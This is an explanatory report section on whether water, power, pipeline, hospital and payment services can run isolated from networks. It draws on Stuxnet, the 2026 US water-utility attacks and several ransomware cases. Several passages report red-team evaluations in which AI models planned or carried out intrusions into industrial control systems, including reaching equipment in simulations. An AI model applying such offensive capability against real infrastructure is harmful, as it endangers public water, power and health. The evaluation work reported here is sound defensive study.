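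## Can critical services run in isolation, and does isolation stop attackers?

An AI model working over the internet cannot reach a pump with no outside connection, whether or not the model has misuse filters. Past attacks show that this isolation is hard to breach, but also that some services soon have problems when cut off.

### What it took to cross an air gap

The best-known attack on an isolated system is Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Security researchers discovered it in 2010, and most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has confirmed this. The plant's control computers had no internet connection, so somebody had to carry the software in, probably on a USB stick. Analysts traced the earliest infections to a few Iranian companies, including suppliers of industrial equipment. According to later press reports,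 Dutch intelligence recruited an engineer to help get the software into the plant.

Stuxnet used four zero-days in Windows and stolen digital certificates that made it look legitimate. It targeted only one particular arrangement of controllers. At Natanz, it changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing operators recordings of normal readings. Iran replaced roughly 1,000 centrifuges, about a tenth of those at the plant.

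An attacker who works over the internet can look around a network, try something and adjust. Stuxnet's makers could not count on being able to do this, so they needed a way to get the software into the building, detailed knowledge of the equipment there, and a program that could carry out the attack without further instructions.

AI makes it easier to learn how to attack industrial equipment. Attackers once might have had to buy a device or study its manuals before they could target it, according to Markus Mueller of the security firm Nozomi Networks, cited in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026). A model can now do much of that studying. But an air gap still makes it much harder to attack thousands of sites at once, because someone has to physically carry the malware into each one, for example on a USB stick. Nobody can check Sloan's guess of a thousandfold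 improvement, and the benefit shrinks if contractors routinely plug in their own laptops.

Natanz was isolated all the time, whereas a company that follows CI Fortify's staged plan may disconnect only after an intruder has got in.

### Attacks that isolation would have stopped

In the last week of July 2026, attackers disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states. According to a warning from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the attackers reached controllers connected to the internet and changed passwords and network addresses, so staff could no longer monitor or control their equipment (The Hacker News, 2026). Some utilities lost water pressure and some had flooding. By December, cybersecurity experts estimated that hundreds of US water facilities had been compromised over the summer (McLaughlin, 2026).

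*Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that these attackers appeared to choose easy targets, such as devices that still had their factory password. They did not need a carrier or a zero-day, and taking those devices off the internet would have blocked this route. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association had kept such technology out of his own system because he thought it would cost too much to secure.

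NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) warns that a contractor's remote access can leave a controller exposed without the owner realising. The attackers it describes were using AI to write attack scripts for controllers, which greatly reduced the time and expertise they needed. The agencies' advice would have been much the same without AI: owners should find every controller, take it off the internet wherever possible, and restrict who can use it.

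Disconnecting a controller does not undo changes that an attacker has already made to it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites a July advisory in which US agencies reported that Iranian hackers had altered controllers' software so that equipment could become unsafe without alerting operators. Stuxnet hid its damage in a similar way, but these attackers did not have to cross an air gap. After disconnecting, a water company therefore has to compare its controllers' software with a trusted copy and test the water directly instead of relying on the readings on screen.

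### AI models in simulated control systems

Mythos Preview completed AISI's "Cooling Tower" simulation in three of ten attempts, which shows that a model can sometimes get from an initial foothold on a network to industrial equipment if nobody intervenes.

Later tests produced higher success rates. In October the consulting firm Booz Allen tested AI models on real industrial equipment in an isolated laboratory. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios, changed their approach when blocked, and moved physical equipment. Starting from a break-in at the edge of the network, they reached the control network in just over 16 minutes.

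At that speed, an attacker could reach the pumps before a company finished the first step of a staged disconnection. But the models still needed a path through the network. Neither this test nor AISI's shows that a model can reach equipment on a physically separate network without a person to carry something in.

The security firm Frenos tested only planning. It gave ten unnamed models information about industrial targets, such as the software that monitors water treatment, and asked them to work out the steps of an attack. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three models produced a complete plan in about 90% of attempts. The best foreign open-weight model did so in 36.2% of attempts, and the best American open-weight model in 5.2%.

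At a success rate of 36.2%, an attacker who made five attempts would have about an 89% chance of getting at least one complete plan, if the attempts were independent. Frenos also used a fairly simple set-up, and its co-founder thinks a better one could have improved the results. But the attacker would still have to work out which of the five plans was sound, and then carry it out.

Attackers also need detailed knowledge of the devices to plan and carry out an attack. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes a report that found Claude could help hackers develop attacks on controllers that water utilities use.

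Even a failed attack on a real plant may do damage, because unexpected traffic or commands can disrupt industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed in 7 out of 10 attempts at the "Cooling Tower" simulation, but those failed attempts might still have caused harm in a working plant. On the other hand, simulations can leave out mechanical safeguards such as relief valves.

### Running water and power by hand

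The July attacks gave dozens of water utilities an unplanned test of manual operation. In Braham, a Minnesota city of about 1,700 people, attackers shut down the controls of the well and treatment plant. For a time the city had only the water in its tower, according to Stengle and Tucker (2026), in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant*. Officials asked residents to use less water, and workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow within a couple of hours.

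Attackers hit more than 30 systems in Minnesota, but most had much less trouble. Plymouth, a city of about 80,000 people, lost communication with its water equipment and restored it by Tuesday afternoon. Its crews kept the system running, with no effect on water levels or quality. Across the country, most affected utilities switched to manual control to keep running, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity*. Some utilities elsewhere had to tell customers to boil their water, though *Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI* notes that officials reported no evidence of unsafe drinking water.

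Braham had time to act because a water tower keeps the pipes under pressure while the pumps are off. If pressure drops, dirty water can get into the pipes. SecureWorld's *Coordinated Cyberattack Taps into Minnesota's Water Systems* calls the state's escape "a narrow margin". Suppose a town of 1,700 uses 100 gallons per person a day and has 100,000 gallons in its tower. The tower would be empty after about 14 hours, so staff would need to reach the pumps and get them running before then.

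Power companies have less time because they store little electricity. On 23 December 2015, attackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers of three regional companies in Ukraine. They had entered the office networks months earlier through infected emails, then used stolen logins to reach the control systems and open circuit breakers. They also disabled equipment that the companies needed to close the breakers remotely. Engineers drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and the power was back within about six hours.

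The Ukrainian companies recovered quickly because their breakers had manual controls and their staff knew how to use them. But workers had to operate some substations by hand for more than two months afterwards. A company with fewer field staff or more automated substations might take longer to restore power, and would struggle to keep up manual work for as long. Separating the control systems from the office networks could have blocked the attackers' path, although anyone who relied on remote access would have had to work on site.

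These cases are good evidence that water and power companies can survive hours or days without their normal controls, but weaker evidence that they can last the weeks or months CI Fortify aims for. The July attacks forced some utilities into "sustained manual operations", according to an email quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, but no public figures show how long those utilities could have continued. The utilities could also still phone a supplier, order chemicals and ask the state for help, which might not be possible in the war that CI Fortify plans for.

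### A pipeline that stopped itself

Colonial Pipeline carries almost half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. On 7 May 2021 the company found ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, on its business computers. The attackers had used an old remote-access account that needed only a password. The company found no evidence that they had reached the pipeline's controls, but shut the pipeline down in case they did.

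The pipeline stayed closed for about five days. Drivers rushed to buy petrol, thousands of filling stations ran out, and supplies took several more days to return to normal. Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, part of which the US government later recovered.

An enclave might have let Colonial keep pumping if managers had been sure that the control systems were separate from the infected ones. Colonial would also have needed a way to run the business without its office computers. Press reports suggested that the company was worried about billing, since it had to record whose fuel it was delivering. A pipeline operator can deliver fuel without invoicing for it immediately, but only if it has planned in advance to keep paper records and collect payment later.

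Colonial was also badly prepared for manual operation. In 2022 the US pipeline safety regulator proposed fining it nearly $1 million, arguing that the company's failure to plan for a manual restart had worsened the effects of the shutdown. The attackers needed to reach only the business network to stop the pipeline, because Colonial had no plan it trusted for operating without that network.

A British power plant also shut down for four days in the summer of 2026 after Iranian-backed hackers broke in, according to a Telegraph report that Sabin cites. The shutdown did not affect the country's wider power supply, which suggests that a large grid can lose one plant without cutting anybody off. A town with a single water plant has no such reserve. The public does not know which devices the hackers reached, so it is unclear whether isolation would have helped.

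### Hospitals on paper

A hospital cut off from its computers can keep treating patients, but more slowly and less safely. In May 2021, ransomware disrupted Scripps Health, which runs several hospitals in San Diego, for about four weeks. Staff wrote notes on paper and sent some patients elsewhere. Scripps estimated its lost revenue and extra costs at about $113 million.

The attack also affected hospitals that had no infected computers. Dameff and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, studied two nearby emergency departments. Ambulance arrivals there rose by about 35% during the attack, and patients waited longer. If several hospitals in a city disconnected at once, they could not all send patients to one another.

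The harm can include deaths. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) compared records of older Americans in hospitals before and during ransomware attacks. It estimated that deaths among patients already in hospital when an attack began rose from about 3 in 100 to about 4 in 100. This suggests that working on paper can be dangerous, but planned isolation should be safer than a surprise attack because the hospital can keep its local record system running, print medication lists beforehand and postpone operations that can wait.

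A hospital can also lose a vital service through a supplier. In June 2024 ransomware struck Synnovis, which runs blood tests for several large London hospitals. The hospitals' own computers still worked, but staff could no longer get most results quickly or match blood to patients in the normal way. The hospitals postponed more than 10,000 appointments and 1,700 procedures. One hospital trust later found that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to a patient's death. If a hospital's enclave leaves out the laboratory, doctors can read a patient's history but may have to guess at a diagnosis without current test results.

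The American Hospital Association (2026) welcomed CI Fortify as "excellent and timely guidance" for hospitals. But CI Fortify concentrates on industrial equipment, and hospitals also depend on information that changes by the hour. A hospital can isolate its generators, ventilation and oxygen supply much as a water plant isolates its equipment. To share records, scans and laboratory results, it needs a local network that connects its departments and can run without the internet.

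### What stands in the way

**Hidden dependence.** Most critical services depend on electricity, as well as on logins and suppliers that operators overlook. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* says that telecommunications, finance, healthcare and transport all need electricity, and that private companies run most of this infrastructure. A hospital's enclave can therefore run only as long as its generator fuel lasts, unless the local power company can also run in isolation. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA wants equipment makers to remove barriers to isolation and service companies to help with the engineering, but operators do not control these firms.

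Isolation rules out remote repairs and delays patches. Patching is already slow, partly because the manufacturer must certify each fix, as an adviser to Elisity told McLaughlin. Sometimes no fix exists. Isolation makes unpatched flaws harder to reach, but reconnecting exposes them again. A utility cut off for three months would have three months of patches to test and install before it could safely reconnect.

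**Staff.** Cavendish, a town in Vermont, has two water and wastewater operators. If a plant needed someone on site around the clock, each would have to work 84 hours a week. A small plant may not need constant attention, and neighbouring towns can lend people, but those towns may be under attack too. Operators also lose manual skills when their work is automated. A "Day Without Internet" drill would reveal staff shortages and lost skills with little risk, provided that staff can switch back if something goes wrong.

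Disconnecting a device costs little if nobody needs the connection, but rebuilding a network and keeping spare equipment is expensive. In a CSO Online article reposted by longform.social, the head of Elisity says that CI Fortify "gets the doctrine right" but that operators have not made the investment needed to carry it out. Steffenson says they hold back because a connection saves money immediately, while the value of resilience is nearly impossible to measure until a service fails.

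Rob Lee, co-founder of the industrial security firm Dragos, suggested to McLaughlin that leaders might have to ask Americans for 15 cents more on their water bills. He was describing a political difficulty, not estimating a cost, but the figure shows why small utilities cannot do this alone. If Braham had 700 customers and each paid 15 cents more a month, the city would raise $1,260 a year, which might buy a few spare parts but not a new control network. A city with a million customers would raise $1.8 million from the same increase.

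Small utilities therefore need outside money or shared services. The American Water Works Association asked Congress for more funding after the July attacks. *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (University of Minnesota, 2026) cites experts who think funding is not keeping up with the threat. The Institute for Security and Technology is considering a "cash for clunkers" scheme to replace equipment that no longer receives patches. Project Franklin, which sends volunteer experts to rural water utilities, plans to reach more utilities through the companies that already provide their security. Its co-leader Jake Braun told McLaughlin that charity could not pay for this work forever.

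Regulation has not filled the gap either. The EPA tried to make water utilities adopt basic cybersecurity measures, but withdrew the requirement after states and industry groups challenged it in court.

No public audit shows how many operators could run in isolation. When CISA launched CI Fortify in May, it had started only "the first couple of assessments" in a pilot. The United States has more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems. The July attacks suggest that many utilities can operate manually for a short time, but those that coped had not been cut off from everything at once.

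### Which services suit isolation

A service is suited to isolation if it can do its main job with equipment and information already on site. The table applies that test to five services.

| Service | What can run inside an enclave | What still needs a connection | Suitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Pumps, treatment and local sensors | Deliveries of fuel and chemicals, links between distant sites | Good, if staff can reach the sites |
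| Electricity | Protection equipment and switching at substations | Coordination between power plants and the grid | Good for local controls, harder for a whole grid |
| Fuel pipelines | Pumps, valves and leak detection | Orders, delivery records and links along the route | Fairly good, with a separate control network and a plan for paperwork |
| Hospitals | Generators, oxygen, bedside equipment, local records | Outside laboratories, specialist advice, transfers | Mixed; urgent care can continue, but with higher risk |
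| Payments | A limited number of small offline purchases | Account balances, fraud checks and settlement between banks | Poor |

Payments depend on a connection because a bank has to know whether money has already left an account. A shop can accept a card offline and collect the money later, but if the account is empty, somebody bears the loss. The risk grows with each hour offline, so banks limit offline purchases.

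Cutting off a payment service can do serious harm, as the ransomware attack on Change Healthcare showed in February 2024. The company handled insurance claims for much of American healthcare. Its owner disconnected its systems, which helped to contain the attack, but pharmacies could not check patients' insurance and many hospitals and clinics went unpaid for weeks. In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals, 94% reported financial damage.

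Payment systems can still isolate some parts, such as backups and the keys that authorise transfers. But to keep money moving, they need independent replacements, as the Estonian proposal recommends. Telephone and internet companies have a similar problem. They can isolate the systems that control their equipment, but the network that carries calls and data has to stay open to customers, and so to some attackers as well.
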